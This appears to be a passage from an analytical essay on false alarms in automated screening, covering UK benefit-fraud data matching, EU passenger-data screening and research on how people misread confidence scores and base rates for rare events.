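The figures also leave out how many of the arrested people were convicted, how many passport officers would have caught anyway, and how many wanted passengers the system missed. The most important omission is the outcome of the 6,831 pattern hits, which heise online does not report separately. These hits test whether the system can find people the police do not already know about. Precision calculated across all hits would barely reflect the precision of the pattern hits, since 97 per cent of all hits came from databases.

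Staff discarded well over half of the hits before anyone approached a passenger. In 2022 they had discarded four in five, passing on 87,845 of 441,608 database hits, according to an earlier Bundestag paper. The police unit had 93 posts in 2024, so even if all its staff only reviewed hits, each would have handled about ten per working day.

This manual review was central to the European Court of Justice's June 2022 ruling (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022), which allowed the EU's passenger data system to continue but limited it to what is strictly necessary. The judges knew that the automated analysis was wrong about five out of six people it flagged, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* by EDRi, a digital rights group. EDRi thinks this alone should have shown that the system was unsuitable. The court instead relied on a rule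 that a person must individually review every match (*Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*). It also required countries to give reviewers clear and objective criteria, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains, and barred self-learning systems, according to EU Reporter.

The court's reasoning is sound for database hits. A reviewer who compares a passenger's date of birth with the one on a warrant has new evidence and can clear a namesake in minutes, so five false hits in six do little harm. A pattern hit comes with no warrant to check. Unless other records are available, the reviewer sees only the bookings that triggered the hit and can judge only whether they look suspicious. Objective criteria make such judgements more consistent but not more accurate.

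### How HMRC mistook holidays for emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally lose it if they move abroad. Many don't report the move. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline records and identified 4,262 who appeared to have left the country for 12 weeks or more.

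Those records show who intended to travel, because airlines submit them before departure. Someone who cancels at the last minute, or who flies out and comes home by ferry, can look like an emigrant. HMRC knew this, and during the pilot experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system and dropped cases where the claimant still seemed to be working in Britain. HMRC then stopped the other families' payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

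Before expanding the scheme in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use and thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It also sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. By October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families.

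The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* describes a woman accused of staying in Norway after a wedding that had been cancelled, and another who had missed her flight because she was in intensive care. Tina Pearson, a single mother with no passport, received a letter saying she had moved to Spain. She thought it was a scam until her money stopped. The scheme did worst in Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, because the Home Office's data do not cover returns through Dublin. Of 826 families investigated there, 744 were entitled to the benefit, so the scheme's precision there was 10 per cent.

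Politicians and reporters quoted several error rates for the scheme, which differ mainly in what they count:

| Error rate | Families counted as wrongly identified | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 39% | 1,411 whose payments HMRC stopped | 3,656 investigations |
| Pilot, 46% | the same 1,411, plus 527 cleared by the payroll check before any suspension | 4,183 matches |
| November 2025, 63% | 14,994 | 23,794 suspensions, 7,781 of them unresolved |
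| January 2026, 71% | about 17,000 | 23,794 suspensions, some still unresolved |
| March 2026, 58% | 13,700 | 23,800 suspensions, about 500 unresolved |
| July 2026, 61% | 14,400 | 23,800 suspensions, about 100 unresolved |

The 71 per cent comes from the count in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Both it and the 63 per cent were too high. HMRC had included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's letter of correction. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, later gave MPs monthly counts of the families cleared, with 10,800 for November and 13,100 for January, so both earlier counts were about 4,000 too high.

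Early results from the same count were misleading because entitled families answered quickly, while HMRC settled most of the invalid claims only in January and February. Of the cases closed by December, 8 per cent were invalid. That share rose to 41 per cent by February, then fell to 39 per cent after appeals. Appeals had also changed the pilot's results. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, about 14 per cent of the claims first judged invalid in the pilot were later reinstated on appeal.

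On the National Audit Office's like-for-like comparison, the error rate rose from 46 per cent in the pilot to 59 per cent in the expansion. Dropping the early payroll check cannot explain this rise, because the auditors counted everyone the check cleared as an error in both periods. Dropping it did increase the number of entitled families who lost money. A simplified version of the check eventually cleared 5,327 families whose payments had already stopped. If HMRC had run this version first, it would have investigated about 18,500 families, and roughly half of their claims would have been invalid. The evidence and the mistakes in the travel data would have been the same, but more than 5,000 families would never have known about them. The National Audit Office left these families out when it announced that "over 8000" genuine claimants had lost payments without warning.

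After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and it attributes the remaining rise to this change. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may not have been entitled. The five-year search may also have produced weaker matches, such as absences from before a child was born. Errors in the other direction are also likely, because HMRC ended payments to families who did not reply, and some of them may have been entitled but, like Pearson, thought the letter was a scam.

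HMRC considered the pilot's results good enough to justify stopping payments at once. It could instead have asked first and stopped the money a month later if nobody answered. For an invalid claim for one child, that extra month costs about £117 at 2026–27 rates. With 9,300 invalid claims and 14,400 valid ones, immediate suspension is worthwhile only if the sudden loss of income does an entitled family less than about £75 of harm. At the pilot's rate of invalid claims, the limit would be about £185. A family that has to gather bank statements, a school letter and medical records while its income is short could easily suffer more than that, even if HMRC later repaid the money. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented but did not measure this harm, and it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited for their payments to resume.

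The search itself was still worthwhile. HMRC puts the savings from the expansion at £60 million, or more than £6,000 for each invalid claim, which would cover the cost of writing to a large number of entitled families.

HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October 2025 and restarted in March 2026 with 50 a week. It now checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data, leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and gives families a month to reply before stopping any payments. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new cases and closed about 650, and nearly half of the claims in the closed cases were invalid. That share may rise if entitled families are again the first to reply. Marks expects total savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024, and HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel to make up some of the difference. HMRC promises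 to exclude absences from before a claim began, which should avoid one of the errors of the five-year search. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) is a parliamentary inquiry into the affair.

### "Three times better than random"

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are loans that new Universal Credit claimants can get before their first benefit payment. A member of staff then approves or refuses each flagged request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

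Calculating precision from a threefold gain requires the base rate. If 1 per cent of requests are fraudulent, about 3 per cent of flagged requests will be fraudulent, and if the base rate is 7 per cent, that share rises to about 21 per cent. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid, so the base rate could be from zero to about 7.5 per cent by value.

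The model may still be justified, because its false alarms do little harm. Flagged requests that staff approve take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. The average advance is about £570. If the delay and paperwork cost an honest applicant £20, a review is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 3.4 per cent. Flagged requests reach that level if at least 1.1 per cent of all requests are fraudulent, but DWP's range is too wide to show whether the fraud rate is that high.

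The total benefit of DWP's model is small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. DWP does not know what the model cost to build and run.

DWP runs the reviews better than most. Staff receive a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests without seeing the scores, and the random requests provide a comparison. The results also revealed a fault in the model, which flagged some older applicants more often than those aged 35 to 44 even though its flags on the older applicants were right less often. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, but its flags were right equally often for both groups. That is weaker evidence of a fault, because more of the fraudulent requests may have used foreign identities. DWP decided to retrain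 the model.

Another DWP programme appears to do worse than chance. In Targeted Case Review, staff re-examine Universal Credit claims, most of them selected by rules that look for signs of error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with 24 per cent in a random sample. DWP replies that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the programme looks for larger ones. This is a reasonable reply, and DWP could test it by applying the same minimum to both. By March 2025 the programme had saved an estimated £581 million for £358 million spent. But random reviews might also have covered their costs, so the savings do not show that the selection rules add anything.

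DWP's experience with housing benefit shows that a pilot can overstate the share of true alarms. In a trial, two-thirds of the claims that an algorithm marked as high risk were indeed incorrect, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over three years of real use, The Guardian reported, two-thirds of the marked claims were legitimate. DWP spent £4.4 million, or about £22 per claim, checking more than 200,000 claims that turned out to be in order. Two such checks for every incorrect claim found cost DWP only about £44, which correcting that claim could easily recover. The £22 does not include the time and worry of the people investigated.

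### An alarm that outlived its cancellation

In October 2025 a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged an empty crisp packet held by Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, as a gun. The school district's security staff looked at the image, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and told the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived in several cars, pointed guns at Allen, and handcuffed and searched him.

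The second check had given the right answer, but the response went ahead without it. Omnilert, the company that makes the system, said it had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to verify. The software did work that way, but the harm from a false alarm depends on every step from the alert to the police response. If a district's cameras raise 1,000 false alerts a year, reviewers cancel every one, and 1 cancellation in 500 fails to reach someone who has already seen the alert, armed officers will confront two innocent people a year. The precision calculated after review would still be perfect. A district can prevent these confrontations by withholding each alert from anyone who can call the police until a reviewer has confirmed it. This delays the response to a real gun by some seconds, so the rule is sensible only where reviewers are always on duty and quick.

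### When a miss lowers the bar

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff had discussed telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan, the company's standard for a report. When this became public, Canadian ministers demanded changes. OpenAI loosened its criteria and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

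The killings showed how terrible a miss can be, but they are little help in estimating how often such an alarm is right, because nobody hears about the other users who wrote similar things and did nothing. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. Under a strict standard, OpenAI reports 20 of them and 200 other people. Under a looser one, it reports 40 of them and 20,000 others. Of the nearly 20,000 additional people reported, 20 are planning an attack, or about 1 in 1,000.

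Whether one true alarm in 1,000 is enough depends on what the police do in response. That rate would justify a few minutes' search of police files if the search had a fair chance of preventing a massacre. It is much harder to defend sending armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story, or of someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear such a visit may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

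A file search might have mattered in Tumbler Ridge. Police had been to the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from it that they later returned. OpenAI did not know this, and the police did not know about the conversations. Together, the two would have been much stronger evidence than either alone. How strong depends on how many other flagged users live in homes with a similar police record, which the police could count.

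## How people read confidence scores about rare events

The decision rules in the previous section start from the chance that an alarm is right. An operator who sees "95 per cent" beside a name usually has to work out that chance from other figures. Experiments since the 1970s show that most people, including doctors, get it badly wrong.

### Doctors and the 95 per cent answer

In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it that has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. They asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. Among 1,000 people, the test finds the one who is ill and wrongly flags about 50 others, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and 27 said 95 per cent.

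Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014 with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students. Fourteen answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Twenty-seven answered 95 per cent, again the most common answer, according to the paper as quoted in Greenspun's *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (2015).

The question does not state the test's sensitivity, so a respondent could object that it has no exact answer. But 2 per cent assumes that the test catches everyone who is ill, and any lower sensitivity would make the right answer smaller. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) removed the ambiguity by telling 553 American primary care practitioners that the test caught every case and correctly cleared 95 per cent of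 healthy people. The median answer was still 95 per cent, and at least three-quarters of the practitioners gave that figure or higher.

The most famous result of this kind comes from David Eddy's 1982 work on mammograms. In the version in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of the women without it, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8 per cent chance of cancer. *Explaining computation of predictive values* repeats the usual summary that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance at 70 to 80 per cent. Eddy called this an informal sample, so the surveys by Manrai and Morgan are better evidence.

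Two mistakes can produce such answers. People may confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a positive person is sick. Or they may assume that illness and health were equally likely before the test, but otherwise reason correctly. Both mistakes lead to 80 per cent in the taxi problem described earlier, so answers to it cannot show which one people made. With Eddy's figures, equal odds would lead to 89 per cent and the confusion to 80 per cent, so answers between 70 and 80 fit the confusion better. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* likewise reports that clinicians often mistake sensitivity for precision, and that only 10 per cent of their answers are right when the figures are given as conditional probabilities. An operator who makes this mistake will read a supplier's "95 per cent sensitivity" as a 95 per cent chance that the person on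 the screen is a true case.

Doctors sometimes take the base rate into account but use one that is far too high. Morgan and colleagues also asked practitioners about realistic patients, including a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk of breast cancer. The median practitioner gave her a 5 per cent chance of having it, where the evidence supports 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate rose to 50 per cent, when the correct figure was 3 to 9 per cent. The evidence puts the likelihood ratio of a positive mammogram between 13 and 33, which would raise a 5 per cent chance to between 41 and 63 per cent. The answer of 50 per cent was therefore a reasonable conclusion from a base rate about 20 times too high. Because the error was in the base rate, a card showing the true rate might have corrected it, but lessons in Bayes' theorem would not have.

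The practitioners' median estimate of the chance of cancer stayed at 5 per cent after a negative mammogram, as if the result were uninformative. Their errors would also have affected patients. In another scenario, a man with no pain or difficulty urinating had a positive urine culture. His chance of having an infection was at most 8 per cent, but 71 per cent of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics.

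### Counting people instead of percentages

Natural frequencies are risks stated as counts of people from one group. In percentages, the running example with the better classifier has 0.01 per cent of people as true cases, and the classifier flags 99 per cent of true cases and 1 per cent of everyone else. In natural frequencies, 1 person in a group of 10,000 is a true case, and the classifier will almost certainly flag that person. It will also flag about 100 of the other 9,999, so about 1 in 101 flagged people is a true case.

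The second version leaves the reader little arithmetic to do. Every count comes from the same 10,000 people, so the numbers 1 and 100 already reflect how rare true cases are. A statement such as "the classifier flags 99 in 100 true cases and 1 in 100 other people" also uses counts, but they come from two separate groups of 100, so the reader still has to factor in the base rate.

In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of two decades of experiments on Bayesian reasoning. Their main finding, as reported in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), was that 4 per cent of people solved the problems when the figures were probabilities and 24 per cent when they were natural frequencies. Medical students also did better with natural frequencies in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple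 and complex inference tasks*, which included problems with two or three pieces of evidence. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* added diagrams that split a group into sick and healthy people, then split each of these groups by test result.

| Task | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
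| Medical students, average of four problems | 7% | 45% |
| Diagram study, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Diagram study, tree diagram | 22% | 60% |

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, whose 1995 experiments began this line of research, argued that human minds evolved to learn from events met one at a time, long before anyone used percentages. Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman replied in 2007 that counts help because they show clearly that true alarms are a subset of all alarms. If Barbey and Sloman are right, other formats that show this relationship should help too.

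The diagram study gives some support to Barbey and Sloman, since a tree more than tripled the share of correct answers even when it showed probabilities. But counts alone did better than a tree with probabilities. People may find counts more natural, or counts may only leave them less to calculate. The combination of counts and a tree did best, so designers of alarm screens can use both without knowing which explanation is right.

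Three in four people in the meta-analysis failed even with natural frequencies, and *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* points out that its participants included medical professionals. Weber and colleagues found that many participants translated the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. They discuss this as a possible case of the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops people from seeing an easier one.

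People also seem unable to tell which format they have understood. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, hardly anyone given percentages could work out what a test result meant, while almost 30 per cent of those given counts could. Yet the two groups rated the information about equally useful. So an agency that asks staff whether they find a score helpful will learn little about whether they can interpret it.

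The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes an experiment in which brief training with frequency trees made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more coherent, meaning more consistent with the rules of probability. Coherent estimates can still be wrong if the analysts start from the wrong base rate. Participants in most of these experiments also receive every figure they need, whereas the screen in the running example shows only "95 per cent".

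### Rare things are easy to miss

People who search for rare items themselves tend to make the opposite error. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

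Trained staff also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly qualified American airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5 per cent or fewer did. After a run in which many bags contained threats and the screeners learned at once whether they were right, they did better on the next bags, few of which contained threats.

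Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs came closer to realistic rates in 2014 with data from a mobile phone game about airport security. Players found 92 per cent of contraband items of types that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only 27 per cent of those of types that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent. Players still came across other contraband much more often, so a screener who almost never finds anything might do worse.

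People give too little weight to rarity in base-rate neglect and seem to give it too much in the prevalence effect. One difference is how they learn the base rate. Doctors read it as a number in the problem, while searchers experience it by checking hundreds of bags without weapons. Koehler's review had already concluded that people make more use of base rates they learn through experience. Searchers are also partly right to be reluctant to report a weapon. When weapons are rare, a doubtful shape is less likely to be one, so a searcher who only wanted to maximize accuracy should demand stronger evidence. This reluctance becomes a mistake when missing a weapon does far more harm than checking a bag again.

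The effect also reaches classifiers, because they learn from examples that people label. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students sorted photographs of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells.

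Organisations often try to remove such errors by taking a majority vote, but here the votes of seven students missed even more. If each of three independent voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Voting therefore makes things worse once the typical voter misses more than half of the true cases.

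Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Of the unlabelled cells, 20 per cent were cancerous. Users also judged feedback cells, whose correct label the app already had, and found out after each one whether they were right. For some users, 20 per cent of the feedback cells were cancerous, and for others 50 per cent. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

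With 20 per cent feedback and yes-or-no answers, individual users missed more than a third of the cancerous cells, and groups of nine missed 28 per cent. Balanced feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities also reduced the groups' misses, because users could express doubt by answering 40 per cent instead of "no".

The largest improvement came from recalibrating the probabilities with the formula

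new log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and α and β come from the cells with known labels. Correcting each user separately raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60 per cent. But when Epping and colleagues averaged these answers and corrected the average again, misses fell to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at about 3 per cent. Neural networks trained on the various sets of labels had much the same strengths and weaknesses as the labels themselves.

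These methods would not be enough for the running example, where 1 person in 10,000 is a true case. One cell in five is 2,000 times that rate. If labellers missed 9 per cent of true cases and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of everyone else, only 0.3 per cent of their positive labels would be correct. Someone would first have to find a group with many more true cases, or check every positive label by another method.

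### What frequent false alarms do to people

People who learn from experience that most alarms are false may stop responding to them. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those with the least reliable system responded to roughly a quarter of its alarms.

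Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because a response worth making to one alarm is then worth making to all of them. In the running example, 99 of 10,098 alarms are true. An operator who responded to 1 per cent of the alarms at random would catch about one of the 99 true cases, and the whole system's sensitivity would fall from 99 to about 1 per cent.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which patients' monitors raised 5,070 alarms. No action was needed for 87 per cent of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent of those on the ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond to patients whose monitors had raised many needless alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, and some of the delay may have been sensible, since a nurse may know that a particular child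 keeps knocking a sensor loose. But the nurse would also have taken longer to respond to an urgent alarm from that child.

False alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at American air traffic control centres, 45 per cent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more of them unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or reacting more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own displays, so they can judge each warning. They also faced only about one false warning for every true one, compared with about a hundred for every true one among the ward nurses.

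### What a displayed score does to the person who reads it

A confidence score might solve both problems by showing people which alarms deserve attention. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI system's answer and could then change their own. The system was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when high confidence went with a right answer or low confidence with a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the labels were the wrong way round.

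In one experiment, misleading confidence labels led people to give up correct answers for wrong ones that the system marked as highly confident. On the study's own measures, people were even more prone to reject right answers marked as low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues, who ran the study, call a single confident error "miscalibrated", although even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident errors. The experiment therefore compared helpful labels with misleading ones, and a real calibrated system would show some of each.

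Other experiments found less benefit. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people visual puzzles and 80 people questions from an American law school entrance test, with an AI system that was right 60 per cent of the time. In the visual puzzles, people who also saw the system's probabilities were right 60.5 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than people who saw only its answer. In the law school questions, the two groups scored 47 and 48.5 per cent. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. People who saw probabilities in the visual puzzles rated them clearer than the other kinds of explanation. Readers of prenatal test results similarly liked percentages that they could not use.

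Experts may respond differently, but there is little evidence about them. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at each stage. The AI system that advised them was right 81 per cent of the time. Confidence below 90 per cent lowered the clinicians' trust and made them take longer. The results show a small increase in trust with high confidence that chance could explain (p = 0.169), though the paper's summary describes the increase as substantial.

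Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence scores reduced accuracy by a statistically significant 1.5 percentage points, which they attribute to over-reliance. They report a larger drop of 8.7 points for low confidence scores but describe it as not statistically significant. Two estimates from one model should not differ so much in precision, so at least one figure may be a misprint. The stages also came in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scores from practice or fatigue.

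A displayed confidence score can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI system, and then 40 alone again. The system was right 80 per cent of the time and its confidence averaged about 80 per cent, while the participants were right 64 per cent of the time.

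In the second stage, people gave their confidence in each prediction before seeing the system's answer, but their confidence still moved towards the system's. It stayed closer to the system's in the third stage, when people worked without the system, though less so among those who learned after each prediction whether they were right. People's accuracy did not change. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the system, so the shift made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate people had been slightly more confident, but that link disappeared. However, every participant worked with the system, so there was no comparison group for measuring how far confidence would have drifted without it.

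If the same thing happens to people who review alarms, their confidence is weaker evidence than it appears. A reviewer who says "I'm 90 per cent sure" after a month of seeing scores of 95 may have picked up some of that confidence from the scores.

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, connect this research with the older experiments on doctors. They propose treating over-reliance on AI as a form of base-rate neglect, in which the user mistakes the system's reliability for the probability that its suggestion is right. To counter this, their interface first asks for the user's own estimate, then shows the system's suggestion, sensitivity and false positive rate, and calculates the combined probability. A slider lets the user see how the result changes with the starting estimate. They have built a prototype but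 have not tested it on users.

The idea suits rare events in principle, but two details could make it fail. Users give the first estimate as a percentage, and people seldom think in hundredths of a per cent. A user who rounds 0.01 per cent up to 1 per cent and applies a likelihood ratio of 99 will get a probability of 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Users also see the case details before giving the estimate. If a user bases the estimate on the same journeys or image that the classifier analysed, the calculation counts that evidence twice.

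None of these experiments on displayed confidence involved a rare event. Someone who always followed the system in the income task would have been right 80 per cent of the time, while someone who believed every alarm in the running example would be right 1 per cent of the time. Over-reliance would therefore do far more damage when the event is rare. But an operator who keeps finding that a "95 per cent" alarm is false may lose all trust in the scores, as the nurses seem to have done with their monitors. The experiments were too short to show which tendency is stronger. At a precision of 1 per cent, an operator who checked 40 alarms would have a two in three chance of finding no true case.

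The Swedish breast screening trial described in the previous section is closer to real conditions, because few of the women had cancer. Radiologists who could see the software's risk score found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so specialists can evidently use scores for rare events without believing every high one. However, the trial also changed how many radiologists read each image, so it does not isolate the effect of seeing the score. The score was also a rating from 1 to 10, which did not look like a probability.

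### How many false alarms the public would accept

Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, asked 1,550 Finnish adults about automated passenger screening. Half read about air travel and half about ferries. Each saw a picture of 200 passengers, some of whom a computer had flagged. Police had then checked the flagged passengers and found real suspects and false alarms, whose numbers varied between respondents from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 30 respectively. Respondents chose whether to prioritize catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or the privacy of innocent passengers.

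Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose security would presumably accept more than 10, and someone who chose privacy would accept fewer. Wernick and colleagues used these answers to estimate the acceptable number of false alarms, which was 25.8 per 200 air passengers and 22.1 per 200 ferry passengers, or 12.9 and 11.1 per cent. The paper's headline figures of 14.7 per cent for air travel and 9.7 per cent for sea travel are the estimates for women asked about flights and men asked about ferries, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of travel.

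Either rate would overwhelm a real screening system. With a false positive rate of 12.9 per cent, Germany's screening of air passengers in 2024 would have produced nearly 20 million hits instead of about 214,000. Each member of the police unit that reviews hits would have had almost 1,000 to check per working day. Wernick and colleagues calculate that the EU would need about 140,000 manual checks a day. In the running example, the same rate would produce 129,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

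The respondents probably did not have such numbers in mind. The picture gave them counts, the format that helps people most, but only for 200 passengers. On average, 2 of the 200 were real suspects, which is 100 times the base rate in the running example. A respondent who accepted 26 false alarms to catch 2 suspects accepted 13 false alarms per suspect. At 1 true case in 10,000, the same false positive rate would produce about 1,300 false alarms per suspect.

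The number of real suspects made no detectable difference to respondents' answers, although some saw a system that had caught four and others saw one that had caught nobody. Respondents may therefore not have been weighing false alarms against suspects caught, and many may have been stating a general preference for security over privacy. If so, the estimate of 26 depends heavily on the researchers' decision to show between 1 and 30 false alarms, and a survey that showed up to 100 might have found that Finns accept far more.

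Wernick and colleagues suggest other reasons for the high tolerance, including Finns' trust in their police and a tendency to think that false alarms happen to other people. Only 2 per cent of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that suffers discrimination in Finland. The scenario also assumed that police always recognise an innocent passenger when they check, so no false alarm led to a missed flight or an arrest. A new survey could separate these explanations by giving some respondents the picture of 200 people and telling others how many travellers the same rate would flag across the country each year.

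## What a confidence claim should tell the person who decides

An operator who sees only "95 per cent match" cannot supply what the screen leaves out, however good their training. A complete claim about an alarm contains seven things:

- what the number measures, and what counts as a true case
- the population on which someone tested the classifier, and when
- the base rate in that population
- the share of similar alarms that proved true
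- how uncertain that share is
- the share of true cases that the classifier misses
- which facts the score used and which it left out

The first item prevents the common mistake of treating support for one claim as support for another. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, treats where a trace came from, what a person did, and whether that was an offence as separate questions. A face match helps answer only the question of where the trace came from. In the fourth item, "similar" alarms are those with about the same score.

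Suppose the classifier in the running example screens travellers, and the "95" measures how closely a person's journeys resemble those of known true cases. In the first half of 2026 it raised 1,000 alarms with scores of 90 or more. Investigators followed up 400 of these, chosen at random, and found 12 true cases and 380 innocent people. They could not resolve the other 8. Testers also ran the records of 50 true cases that the developer had never used through the classifier, which missed 5. The alarm could then read:

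> About 3 in 100 alarms like this one are true cases (probably between 2 and 8 in 100). This person's score of 95 out of 100 measures how closely their journeys resemble those of known true cases, and is not a probability. The figure of 3 in 100 comes from 400 alarms with scores of 90 or more, checked between January and June 2026. About 1 in 10,000 of the travellers screened was a true case. The classifier misses about 10 in 100 true cases (probably between 3 and 22). The score uses routes, tickets and travel dates, but not police files, identity documents or interviews.

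The range of 2 to 8 reflects both chance and the unresolved cases. The lower end assumes that all 8 unresolved cases are innocent, and the upper end assumes that they are all true. A busy operator needs the first line in large type, written as a count of alarms because people understand counts better than percentages. The operator can open the rest when a case is difficult. The figures come from the audits described earlier.

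### Probability or likelihood ratio

The "3 in 100" figure already includes the base rate. The supplier could instead report only a likelihood ratio and leave the operator to apply the base rate. If the odds are 1 to 9,999 before the score and 3 to 97 after it, the ratio is about 300. The screen would show that a score this high is about 300 times more probable for a true case than for anyone else.

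Forensic scientists prefer this second form. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute has used likelihood ratios in all its work since 2010, and a European network was trying to introduce them in nearly sixty laboratories. The Forensic Science Regulator also prefers a calculated ratio where there are enough data. Experts should warn that the ratio does not show which side's account is more likely to be true, because that depends on all the evidence and is for the court to judge. An expert who gave a probability of guilt would have to assume a starting probability before hearing the other witnesses, and so would decide part of the case.

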